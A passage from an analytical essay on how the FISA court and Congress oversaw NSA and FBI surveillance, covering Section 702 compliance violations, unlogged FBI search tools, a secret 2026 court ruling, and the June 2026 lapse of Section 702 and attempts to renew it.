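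Until that month, none of the judges who approved the phone-records program had fully explained in writing why the law allowed it. emptywheel had suspected this when the first documents came out, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) confirmed it after examining the program. Walton's December 2008 opinion addressed the narrower question of whether other privacy laws stopped phone companies from handing over the records. Boasberg said in 2026 that judges write opinions mainly about programs, because a routine wiretap leaves little to explain. The phone-records order clearly authorized a program, yet for seven years each judge could renew it because others had, without having to defend the reasoning.

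The government then asked the court to approve the most intrusive part of Stellar Wind, the collection of the content of calls and emails. Howard approved the orders on January 10, 2007. The 1978 law required a judge to find probable cause that a foreign power was using each "facility" under surveillance, which had usually meant a phone number or an email account. The government argued that a facility could be one of the large gateways that carry international traffic, and that NSA staff would then decide which foreign numbers and addresses to monitor. Howard accepted this, and Bush let his own program end.

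The renewal went to a different judge, Roger Vinson, who refused on April 3, 2007, to continue the foreign surveillance on the same terms. He held that the law required a judge, not the NSA, to find probable cause for the particular numbers and addresses. He later approved a version that gave the court a say over them. Officials complained that this version was slow and forced them to drop foreign targets. In August, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government monitor people abroad without individual court orders.

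Vinson's decision is better evidence against the rubber-stamp charge than any of the percentages, because he refused something the government badly wanted and the government had to change the program. But Howard had approved the same theory less than three months earlier, and the government needed only four months to get a law that removed the obstacle.

More recent refusals have been narrower. In February 2025 the court rejected a new package of rules, called a certification, for collecting information about drug trafficking under Section 702. According to ODNI (2025), the court wanted the NSA and the CIA to apply a stricter test before keeping or searching for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote their rules, and the court approved the certification on April 9.

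### Two readings of "relevant"

Judge Claire Eagan finally explained the phone-records program in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013). She issued it on August 29, twelve weeks after Snowden's first disclosures and six weeks after she signed the renewal it explained. Section 215 covered only things "relevant" to an investigation. Eagan reasoned that investigators could not know in advance which calls would lead to an unknown terrorist, and that they needed all the records to trace his contacts. She concluded that the whole collection was relevant, even though almost none of the individual records would ever matter. She also noted that no phone company had challenged an order to hand over its records.

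Eagan also relied on Congress's renewals of Section 215. She saw no need to ask how many members had used their chance to learn about the program, although the House intelligence committee had kept the 2011 paper from the rest of the House. The court thus treated Congress's votes as approval of its reading of the law, and members of Congress cited the court's approval as a reason to vote yes.

On May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected Eagan's reading in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*. Lynch (2015) wrote for a unanimous panel of three judges. The passage that Steptoe quotes shows that the government conceded most of the records contained nothing directly relevant, but called them relevant because the NSA might one day find something relevant by sifting through them. Lynch called this "unprecedented and unwarranted". He reasoned that records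 had to be relevant to a particular investigation, and the government was building a store for investigations that did not yet exist. He also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the program, since the public and many legislators had not known what the FISA court had decided. Because the judges found that the program went beyond the statute, they did not rule on whether it was constitutional.

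Hearing both sides does not by itself explain why the Second Circuit ruled against the program. William Pauley, the trial judge whose ruling it overturned, had also heard both sides and found the program lawful, as ASIL notes. In June 2015, Judge Michael Mosman of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered a brief from opponents of the program and wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit. He approved bulk collection for the 180 days that Congress had allowed for winding it down.

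The government can therefore win even when someone argues against it in court, but an opponent can appeal, as the ACLU did after Judge Pauley ruled against it. Between 2006 and 2013, the government had no reason to appeal the phone-records orders, the people whose records it collected did not know the orders existed, and the phone companies chose not to appeal.

### Applying the four questions

| Decision | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
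|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollar-Kotelly, internet metadata, 2004 | Yes | Yes about the scale | Yes | Approved with limits | Acquiescence |
| Howard and later judges, phone records, 2006 to 2013 | Yes | Yes about the scale, not always about how the NSA used the records | Yes | Approved with limits | Acquiescence in the collection itself |
| Howard, content of calls and emails, January 2007 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Approved | Acquiescence |
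| Vinson, the same surveillance, April 2007 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Refused the same terms, and the government complied | Oversight worked, until Congress changed the law |
| Four judges, Carter Page, 2016 and 2017 | Yes | No | – | – | Evasion |

The judges had a better excuse than the intelligence committees, because their job was to apply the law, not to decide whether a program was wise. Kollar-Kotelly also wrote down her reasons and set limits that had not existed when the program ran on the president's authority alone. But the government was open with all of these judges about wanting to collect nearly everyone's phone records, and any of them could have refused to sign. They did not learn until early 2009, however, that the NSA had been breaking the limits they had set.

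## How the FISA court responds when agencies break its rules

The FISA court usually attaches conditions when it approves a surveillance program. Since 2009 the government has repeatedly had to tell the judges that an agency had broken those conditions, sometimes for years. The judges have sharply criticized the agencies and made them change their methods, but they have usually let the collection continue.

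### How violations reach the judges

Most of these rulings concern Section 702. Under that law, the government submitted certifications to the court each year, with rules for choosing targets, keeping and sharing what it collected, and running queries. The court did not approve individual targets. A query is a search of messages an agency already holds, for example by an American's name or email address. Because foreigners write to Americans, an agency that targets only foreigners still collects many Americans' messages, and it can use queries to find those messages.

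The court's rules require the government to report any violation that agency staff or Justice Department lawyers discover. The judge can demand explanations, and the agency usually offers new procedures, training or software. At the next yearly review, the judge considers both whether the agency's rules are lawful and whether the agency is likely to follow them. If she is not satisfied, she orders the government to fix the problem within 30 days or stop the collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the statute, which leaves that choice to the government.

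The judges have no investigators of their own. Walton told *The Washington Post* in August 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance" and depends on what the government reports. He added that other courts are in the same position. But most other courts have an opposing party that will watch for violations and report them.

### The alert list, 2009

When the court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, it let the NSA search them only for numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had also been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of phone identifiers. The NSA had been doing this since the earliest days of the court-approved program. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list had approval under the court's standard.

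The NSA explained that its staff had thought the limit applied only to records already in its archive. In his order of March 2, 2009, Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". He concluded that the court had approved the program based on "a flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records, and that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The NSA also admitted that nobody there had fully understood how the whole system worked.

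Walton had asked in January whether he should use his contempt powers against the people responsible or refer them to investigators. In March he did neither. He let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred it from searching them without the court's approval for each identifier, except to counter an imminent threat to someone's life. The NSA then reviewed the system and found further violations. In September the court let it approve identifiers itself again.

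For six months, the NSA lost a power it valued, which was a real penalty. But the judges had been renewing the program for nearly three years based on a false description, and they could not have corrected that description until the government did.

### Domestic messages in foreign collection, 2011 and 2017

In May 2011 the government disclosed a problem with the NSA's "upstream" collection under Section 702, which takes messages from the internet's main cables. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) explains that the NSA sometimes picked up messages in bundles. If one email in a bundle mentioned a target's address, the agency could acquire the whole bundle, including emails unrelated to the target.

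After the NSA examined a sample of about 50,000 items, Judge John Bates estimated that it was collecting tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year. These were a tiny share of the more than 250 million internet communications it collected annually under Section 702, but the law was supposed to cover only foreigners abroad. On October 3, 2011, Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the domestic messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He also complained that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program for the third time in less than three years.

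The NSA had to fix the rules or stop, and it chose to fix them. It isolated the riskiest bundles and agreed to delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Its analysts still could not search upstream data for Americans. Bates approved the new rules on November 30.

In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been violating the ban on searches far more often than previously reported. The NSA's inspector general had already been examining these searches, but the government had not mentioned this at a hearing earlier that month. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

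Collyer postponed her decision on the new certifications, and the NSA kept collecting under the old ones. In March 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice known as "abouts" collection. According to Benger and colleagues, the government also destroyed the upstream internet data it had collected. Collyer approved the narrower program in April, and Congress later required the government to give it notice and 30 days to respond before resuming abouts collection.

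This is the clearest case in which a dispute with the court ended a whole kind of collection. The NSA made the change itself, but it did so when it needed a judge's approval and did not have it. The change came five and a half years after Bates first ruled against the program.

### The FBI's searches for Americans, 2018 to 2023

In January 2018 Congress required each agency to record every term it used to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The FBI kept records of its queries but did not mark which ones concerned Americans. It told the court that identifying them would take agents away from investigations and might discourage them from searching at all. Judge James Boasberg rejected the FBI's approach on October 18, 2018, because an overseer could not have told which searches were for Americans.

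Boasberg also found that agents had run large numbers of unjustified searches. Over four days in March 2017, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 phone numbers and online accounts linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems, without the approval its lawyers had told it to get. He held that the FBI's rules "as implemented" violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, in a ruling that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2019) published a year later. At the suggestion of three of the court's outside advisers, known as amici, he wanted agents to write down why a search was justified before they read any messages it returned.

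The government appealed, which gave it more time because Section 702 allows collection to continue during an appeal. In July 2019 the Court of Review ruled against the government on record-keeping but did not decide whether the Constitution also required agents to write down their reasons. The FBI had to revise its procedures, about a year and a half after Congress passed the record-keeping requirement.

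Much larger abuses became public in May 2023, when the government released an opinion that Judge Rudolph Contreras had signed in April 2022. FBI staff had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the identifiers they used had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. They had also run queries on 133 people arrested during protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and more than 20,000 queries on people affiliated with groups suspected in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The FBI at first defended the searches about the protesters, then dropped that defense after a Justice Department review. *The Washington Post* reported more than 278,000 improper searches.

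Contreras called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". He warned that if the bureau's latest reforms failed, the court might have to limit how many FBI employees could use Section 702 data. He approved the certifications anyway, citing the reforms. Agents now had to opt in to searching that data, and large batches of searches needed a lawyer's approval. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, by 2024 the rules required an FBI lawyer to approve every batch in advance.

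Contreras's threat or the reforms seem to have had some effect. In the samples that the Justice Department reviewed, the share of FBI queries that failed the legal standard was 1.8% in the court's April 2023 opinion, 4.2% in April 2024, 1.1% that September and 0.9% in March 2025. The standard requires a query to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. The samples came from different FBI offices, so the changes are hard to interpret. In the March 2025 review, one office had an error rate of 11.6%.

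### A filter whose searches went unlogged

In September 2024 the court said the FBI "seems to be continuing to improve", and ODNI quoted the remark when it released the opinion. A footnote in the same opinion mentioned an FBI computer system feature that the government was still investigating. The feature let an agent pick an FBI case or a monitored account from a menu, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, and read a chosen person's messages.

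The government had to work out whether choosing a person from the filter's list counted as a query. If the agent was only sorting the results of an earlier search, the query rules did not apply again. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that choosing a person ran a new search of the raw data, using that person's account as the search term. The department had no historical data to check whether those searches were lawful. The FBI turned the filter off at the department's direction and promised to notify the court before using it again.

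The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, says that Justice Department officials discovered the filter tool in August 2024. It points out that agents using the tool did not record their reasons or get the approvals that Congress had made mandatory in April 2024. No one has published evidence that the FBI built the tool to escape these rules. But five years after Boasberg and the Court of Review ordered the FBI to keep a record of searches for Americans, its agents could run such searches without leaving a record.

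The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the certifications for another year on March 18, 2025, and ordered further reports on several other violations. A coding error in 2020 kept the FBI from deleting about 72 million messages and other records on time. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion deadline and shared information from them 193 times. The court depends on reports of possible violations, so it has good reason to worry when they arrive late. At the NSA, late reports rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next after the agency changed its reporting software.

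The judge was also dissatisfied with an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was monitoring under Executive Order 12333. This order governs surveillance abroad that needs no FISA court approval, and defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the 1978 law does. The court had told the NSA in 2024 to consider suspending the searches. The NSA answered that suspending them would "significantly degrade" its intelligence reports, and the government later concluded that the searches were lawful. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported that conclusion, but asked for more information instead of ordering the NSA to stop the searches.

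### The secret ruling of March 17, 2026

A year later the court renewed its approval again and objected to filtering tools at more than one agency. The ruling is classified, so the public knows its contents only from press reports, administration statements and remarks by senators. The account below could change once the text is published.

According to an April story in *The New York Times*, which drew on unclassified talking points from the administration, the judge counted using these tools to isolate an American's messages as a search for that American. The agencies would therefore have to follow the same rules as for any other query, and the court ordered them to rebuild the tools. The Brennan Center, relying on the same newspaper and *The Washington Post*, says that the FBI, apparently with the Justice Department's consent, had been using a tool similar to the one it shut down in 2025,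 and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The administration described the ruling more mildly in a statement quoted by *The Washington Times* (2026), saying that the court had found the administration's proposed approach "could present deficiencies".

Senator Ron Wyden had warned about a secret interpretation of Section 702, saying that when it was eventually declassified, Americans would be "stunned that it took so long" and that Congress had been debating the law with too little information. Some reporters linked his warning to the ruling, but Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that he was referring to a different classified opinion.

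The court's approval lasts until March 17, 2027, so the agencies could keep collecting even after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. They may also be able to delay changing the tools. In an April 16 speech in the Congressional Record (2026), a senator said that earlier administrations had worked with the court to fix such problems, but that this one was reportedly appealing to avoid ever fixing them. The fullest public account of the appeal is VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), a technology site's summary of a WIRED investigation. *Senators* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit the tools, and attributes this to a written question from Senator Alex Padilla. An appeal is lawful, and the government may have a good argument that sorting messages is not searching them, but Americans cannot judge that argument while the opinion is secret.

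### The fight to publish it

The Justice Department gave the classified opinion to Congress in April, while both chambers were debating whether to renew Section 702. Senator Wyden wanted the Senate to require the opinion's release in a bill extending the law for 45 days. According to The American Prospect (2026), Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected to passing the extension with that requirement. He and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, sent the administration a letter instead. They wrote that they "expect" the government to publish the opinion within 15 days so that it can inform the debate, according to the text in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Wyden's office.

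The government did not publish the ruling by May 15. On June 3 Wyden (2026) wrote to every senator that the ruling described "serious abuses", and left a classified description of the court's findings for them to read in the Senate's secure offices. Senator Dick Durbin, who had read the ruling, told colleagues it would change how they saw the law.

The government must review significant FISA court opinions for declassification and publish them within 180 days. ODNI (2025) released the March 2025 opinion on September 12, two days before the deadline. In July 2026 senators asked Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, in writing whether he would declassify the new opinion on time, and he answered "Yes", according to VPNLab.io, citing WIRED. The deadline for that opinion passed on September 13. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is responsible for publishing it, according to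 *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Clayton and Blanche that the continued secrecy broke the law, and demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, also accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October and sued for it in a federal court in Washington on November 24. The government had not released it by early December.

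This delay kept the opinion from voters, though not from the FISA court, which wrote it. It also made it harder for legislators to explain their votes. Cotton shares some of the responsibility, because when the administration needed a bill from the Senate, he could have supported a legal requirement, which would have been harder to ignore than a letter.

### What the 98.9% figure leaves out

In fact sheets from March 2026, the agencies defended their record by citing a 98.9% FBI compliance rate for searches of Americans, but did not mention the court's objections. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate, 98.6%, in October 2025, but would not conclude that the FBI's problems with queries were "entirely in the past". VPNLab.io reports both figures.

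The Brennan Center objects that such rates omit searches that nobody logged. Since 2024 the Justice Department has had to audit every FBI query about an American. By March 14, 2025, it had reported results to the court for 4,732 queries, of which 31 had broken the standard. These were queries that agents had labeled as concerning Americans or people they presumed to be American. They did not include searches through the participants filter or, initially, any queries that agents had mislabeled as concerning foreigners.

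For example, suppose an agency logs 1,000 searches, of which 11 are improper. Its compliance rate is 98.9%. Suppose its staff also run 1,000 searches through an unlogged tool, and 89 of those are improper. The true rate is then 95%, with 100 improper searches rather than 11, but the published rate is still 98.9%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be better or worse. For the first FBI filter, the real numbers may be impossible to recover. Demand Progress, another group that wants tighter limits, likewise says the government kept no audit trail for the use of the tools in the 2026 ruling.

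The same gap affects the FBI's count of searches. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported that the count rose from 5,518 to 7,413. Part of the rise could come from agents returning to logged searches after the filter was turned off, but nobody outside the government can test this.

The compliance rate suggests that agents who use the official search page now mostly follow the rules, which they plainly did not do in 2020, but it cannot show that the FBI as a whole complies.

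### A working court, or one with weak sanctions?

Defenders of the system can point out that the government reported all these violations to the court and the judges took them seriously. The NSA lost its freedom to search phone records in 2009 and gave up one kind of collection in 2017. In its March 2025 opinion, the court described most of the agencies' efforts to fix recent problems as reasonable. An agency with tens of thousands of employees and old, complicated software will make mistakes, and a long list of disclosed mistakes may mean its auditors are doing their job.

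Critics answer that the agencies keep breaking the rules on searching data they already have. None of the published rulings in this series held an official in contempt. The Brennan Center concludes that Congress should stop relying on the FBI and the Justice Department to police themselves and should require agents to get a court order before reading Americans' messages.

The court was most effective when it withheld something an agency needed. Walton took away the NSA's power to run its own searches, and Bates and Collyer withheld approval until the NSA changed its methods. The judges relied more on warnings and reporting requirements when dealing with the FBI. Contreras raised the idea of limiting access to the data, a sanction short of ending the program, but the court has not publicly used it. The falling error rates were a reason not to, though they did not cover the filter.

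| What the court was overseeing | Told? | Accurate and complete? | Able to act? | Acted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA searches of phone records, May 2006 to January 2009 | Yes, about the program | No | – | – | Evasion |
| The same searches, from March 2009 | Yes | Yes, as the NSA's review went on | Yes | Took over approval of searches, and the NSA complied | Oversight worked, nearly three years late |
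| Domestic messages in upstream collection, from May 2011 | Yes | Yes, after further questions | Yes | Rejected the rules, and the NSA rewrote them | Oversight worked at first |
| NSA searches of upstream data, before October 2016 | In part | No | – | – | Evasion |
| FBI searches for Americans, 2018 to 2023 | Yes, often late | Enough to object | Yes | Ordered better records, but kept renewing its approval | Partly acquiescence |
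| The FBI's participants filter, before the government disclosed it | No | – | – | – | Evasion |
| Filtering tools, March 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Renewed its approval, but reportedly ordered changes | Depends on the appeal |

Much of the evasion in this table may have been unintentional. If nobody at the NSA understood the phone-records system, nobody there could have described it correctly to Walton, and a harsher judge would not have learned of the problem any sooner. An engineer working for the court might have found it sooner, if allowed to inspect the software. The FBI's filter was a similar problem, since even the government took until February 2025 to establish that choosing a name from a menu ran a search.

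In the fifth row, by contrast, the judges had known by 2022 for at least four years that FBI agents were searching their files for Americans without good reason, and they could have refused to renew the certifications until the searches stopped. But refusing might have cut off intelligence about terrorists and foreign spies, even though the problem was what agents did with messages they already had. A judge could reasonably hesitate to do that, and the agencies had little reason to expect a refusal.

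## Expiry dates: what happened when Congress let Section 702 lapse

The FISA court could have stopped the FBI's improper searches by refusing to approve the yearly certifications, but it kept approving them. Section 702 had an expiry date, so Congress could end the power without passing a bill or persuading a judge. Congress let it lapse on June 12, 2026.

### Who has to act

An intelligence program normally continues until Congress passes a law to stop it. That takes majorities in both chambers and usually the signature of a president who wants the program, and a committee chairman can often block the bill by ignoring it. With an expiry date, the power ends unless the agency's supporters pass a law to renew it. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. Forty-one senators are too few to repeal a surveillance law, but they can block its renewal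 without agreeing on what should replace it.

An approaching deadline also gives agencies a reason to inform members they could otherwise ignore. The Justice Department wrote its two papers on the phone-records program when Section 215 was about to expire. But congressional leaders decide when to hold the vote. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU, quoted in States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026), said leaders who wait until the last minute and warn of terrorist attacks can push members into supporting a bill they dislike. The rush can also prevent votes on amendments.

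Earlier deadlines produced mixed results. The Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, expired in February 2008 because the House resisted giving phone companies immunity from lawsuits over Stellar Wind. Five months later Congress passed Section 702 with the immunity included. The 2015 deadline on Section 215 helped end the bulk collection of phone records. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress never revived it after the two chambers failed to agree and President Trump threatened a veto. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702 failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for only two years, at most half the usual period.

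### From April to June 2026

Those two years ran out in April 2026. According to *Keep Pushing*, an EFF post by Guariglia (2026), the critics still wanted a warrant requirement, and Congress extended the law by ten days after an overnight standoff. Late that month the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate did not take it up in time, and a second short extension moved the deadline to June 12.

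By early June supporters seemed close to a deal. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who led the Senate intelligence committee, and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had agreed on a long-term renewal that added some reforms to the House bill but no warrant requirement.

On June 2 Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency and had no intelligence experience. Roll Call's *Surveillance reauthorization stuck amid Trump’s Pulte pick* (2026) reported that he had referred some of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice.

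Early on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against moving toward a final vote on renewal. Seven Republicans voted no, and CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that their key objection was the lack of a warrant requirement. One of them, Mike Lee of Utah, wrote, "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA." John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat to vote yes.

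On June 11 the House considered a stopgap that would have kept the law unchanged until early July, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). The bill needed two thirds of the votes and failed 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted for it and nineteen Republicans against. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called it a "show vote" that Republican leaders had known they would lose. A few hours later Trump announced that he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director, but did not withdraw Pulte. The law expired the next day.

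### A judgment on surveillance or on Bill Pulte?

The vote counts suggest that the Democrats decided the outcome. If all seven Republican senators had switched sides, the June 5 motion would have had 54 of the 60 votes it needed. If all nineteen House Republicans had switched, the stopgap would have had 217 votes to 199, far short of two thirds. Most Democratic leaders openly objected to Pulte. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware told Roll Call that if Trump gave way, "there's enough of us who are willing to support Section 702". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, accused the Democrats of endangering the country by linking the two issues, but conceded that a different nominee would help to "unlock" the votes.

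However, the law was vulnerable in June only because Congress had failed to agree on a long renewal in April, weeks before Trump chose Pulte. Privacy-minded Republicans had blocked earlier attempts to extend it unchanged. DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026) quotes Thomas Massie of Kentucky telling his party's leaders to include a warrant requirement "if you want Republicans to pass this bill".

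The Democrats' objection to Pulte was partly an objection to the surveillance law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans, and called this "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". If agents had needed a judge's approval to read an American's messages, it would have mattered less who ran the intelligence agencies. Himes had not opposed such searches in principle, but he and Massie were worried about the same power.

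Events after the lapse also make it hard to blame the appointment alone. Trump wrote on June 14 that he opposed renewal unless Congress attached the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. On Trump's orders, Clayton skipped his first confirmation hearing. When he appeared in July, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called his performance "abysmal". Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) quotes Jeffries saying that month that Americans could not trust Trump, FBI director Kash Patel or Pulte with their privacy. *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (Silverio, 2026) reports that Schumer and two other Democratic senators said they would not support renewal even once Clayton took office. The Senate has since confirmed Clayton, but Congress still has not renewed the law.

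Congress would most likely have renewed Section 702 in June, with modest reforms, if Trump had chosen someone else. It would have done so in April, before the choice arose, if supporters had accepted a warrant requirement or critics had dropped their demand for one. The House had already passed a three-year bill. The lapse is therefore good evidence that many members distrusted the people who would use the power, and weaker evidence that Congress had turned against the power itself.

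### Why the collection continued

Before the deadline, supporters said losing the law would be dangerous. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "roughly 65 percent" of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on it. But the agencies did not have to stop collecting on June 12, because Congress had provided for a lapse.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition clause, any "order, authorization, or directive" in force when the law expires continues until its own expiration date. In March 2026 the FISA court approved the program for a year, so the agencies may keep collecting under that approval until about March 17, 2027. The old rules and the court's supervision still apply.

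A directive is the government's instruction to a phone or internet company to hand over communications. Companies that comply apparently kept their protection from lawsuits when Section 702 lapsed, although Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, said on June 11 that they would lose it. The Congressional Research Service quotes the clause, under which those protections "shall continue to apply to any directive". A company may challenge a directive in the FISA court, which may order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, interviewed for Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), said the court has 30 days to decide such a challenge. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

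Himes pointed out that nobody had tested the theory in court and asked why Congress would "roll the dice". But the FISA court had considered a similar question in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired. It held that directives issued under that law remained in force and that it could still make a company obey them. The Court of Review upheld the result without discussing whether the lower court had kept its authority. The 2026 wording was similar enough that a company would probably have lost in court.

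Grassley hoped the clause would work but said this was "not a certainty", and he called it "a dangerous assumption" that the program would run smoothly without the law. He expected lawsuits and saw a real chance that collection would stop for a time, and he said that in intelligence work "minutes do matter". Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress should not accept even a small risk when it could "make it zero" by passing an extension. His argument is reasonable for a single deadline, but if Congress followed it every time, no expiry date would ever take effect.

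The clause made the lapse safer but took away much of the pressure to reach a deal. Roll Call reported that by mid-July members had moved on to other business. Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, said the program was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Because the agencies lost nothing right away, the lapse has not tested the claim that they cannot do without Section 702.

### What happens after March 2027

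If Congress passes nothing, the government will generally have to use Title I, the older part of the 1978 law, for collection that Section 702 used to cover. Officials would need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The attorney general may approve some surveillance without a court order, but only of channels that only foreign powers use or of certain property they control, and only if the surveillance is unlikely to pick up Americans' messages.

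Title I of FISA could not replace Section 702 at its present size. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net, gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The FISA court considered 257 applications for ordinary surveillance and searches that year. Many Section 702 targets would not qualify for Title I surveillance, because a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power. The agencies could still intercept some of these targets' messages abroad under Executive Order 12333, which does not require the court's approval.

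Expiry can also remove safeguards. Congress had set the same expiry date for all of Title VII, the part of the 1978 law that contained Section 702, so the lapse also removed sections that required a court order before the government could target an American abroad.

### The letter of June 6

The day after the Senate vote, Cotton and Grassley wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose and find other ways to watch them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the senators also wanted the agencies to draft an executive order, if needed, letting the president authorize the surveillance the expired law had covered.

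The first two requests are ordinary contingency planning, which an overseer who believed the program saved lives might well ask for. The third is more troubling. Cotton and Grassley led the two Senate committees responsible for the surveillance law, and after the Senate had just declined to advance the law's renewal, they asked the executive to prepare to authorize surveillance on its own. An order could lawfully cover surveillance that the 1978 law leaves outside the court's control, but going further would have required Trump to claim, as Bush had with Stellar Wind, that his own powers overrode the statute.

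The letter goes beyond acquiescence because the two chairmen proposed a way around Congress's decision. It is consistent with capture, but Cotton and Grassley also belonged to the president's party and feared an attack during the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations, and either motive could have led them to write it. Whatever their reasons, they put continuing the program ahead of Congress's power to end it. A president who wanted to ignore an expiry date could have cited their letter to justify doing so.

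### The attempt to renew it through the defense bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 in both parties now want to renew it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

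Rounds chose the defense bill because Congress almost always passes it. A member who wants a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole bill to oppose the renewal. Attaching the renewal to the defense bill would undo most of the effect of the expiry date, because critics could no longer block the renewal just by withholding their votes. Congress did the same in December 2023, when it included a four-month extension of Section 702 in the defense bill.

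Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, told The Hill that Congress should act now because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes early next year. According to Silverio, he had also urged Thune to move, saying, "let's just take the win that's on the table". He thus expects his own party, once in the majority, to insist on limits he would rather avoid. Warner also supports renewal without a warrant requirement, though in July he was still demanding a permanent director of national intelligence first, a demand that Clayton's confirmation met.

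The government argues that delay could lead to deaths. In November the attorney general, the director of the CIA and Clayton warned Congress of danger to people in the United States and to troops abroad. Supporters can also point out that the FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though that count omits searches made with tools that didn't log them.

Ron Wyden opposes a lame-duck renewal of Section 702 without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform and that reform now had "a huge following on both sides of the aisle". On November 12 Demand Progress and 26 other groups, including the ACLU and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates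 to Congress* (2026) argues that members should debate and vote on reforms openly. The groups want to require a court order before agents search for Americans' private messages, and to ban the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to get. Demand Progress also accused Jim Himes, in *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump’s Surveillance Agenda* (2026), of helping the administration weaken his own party's bargaining position.

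As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defense bill and had not decided whether to include Section 702. The anoni.net article of December 4 reported no later decision, and Congress had not restored the law by then.

### Committee leaders and the rest of Congress

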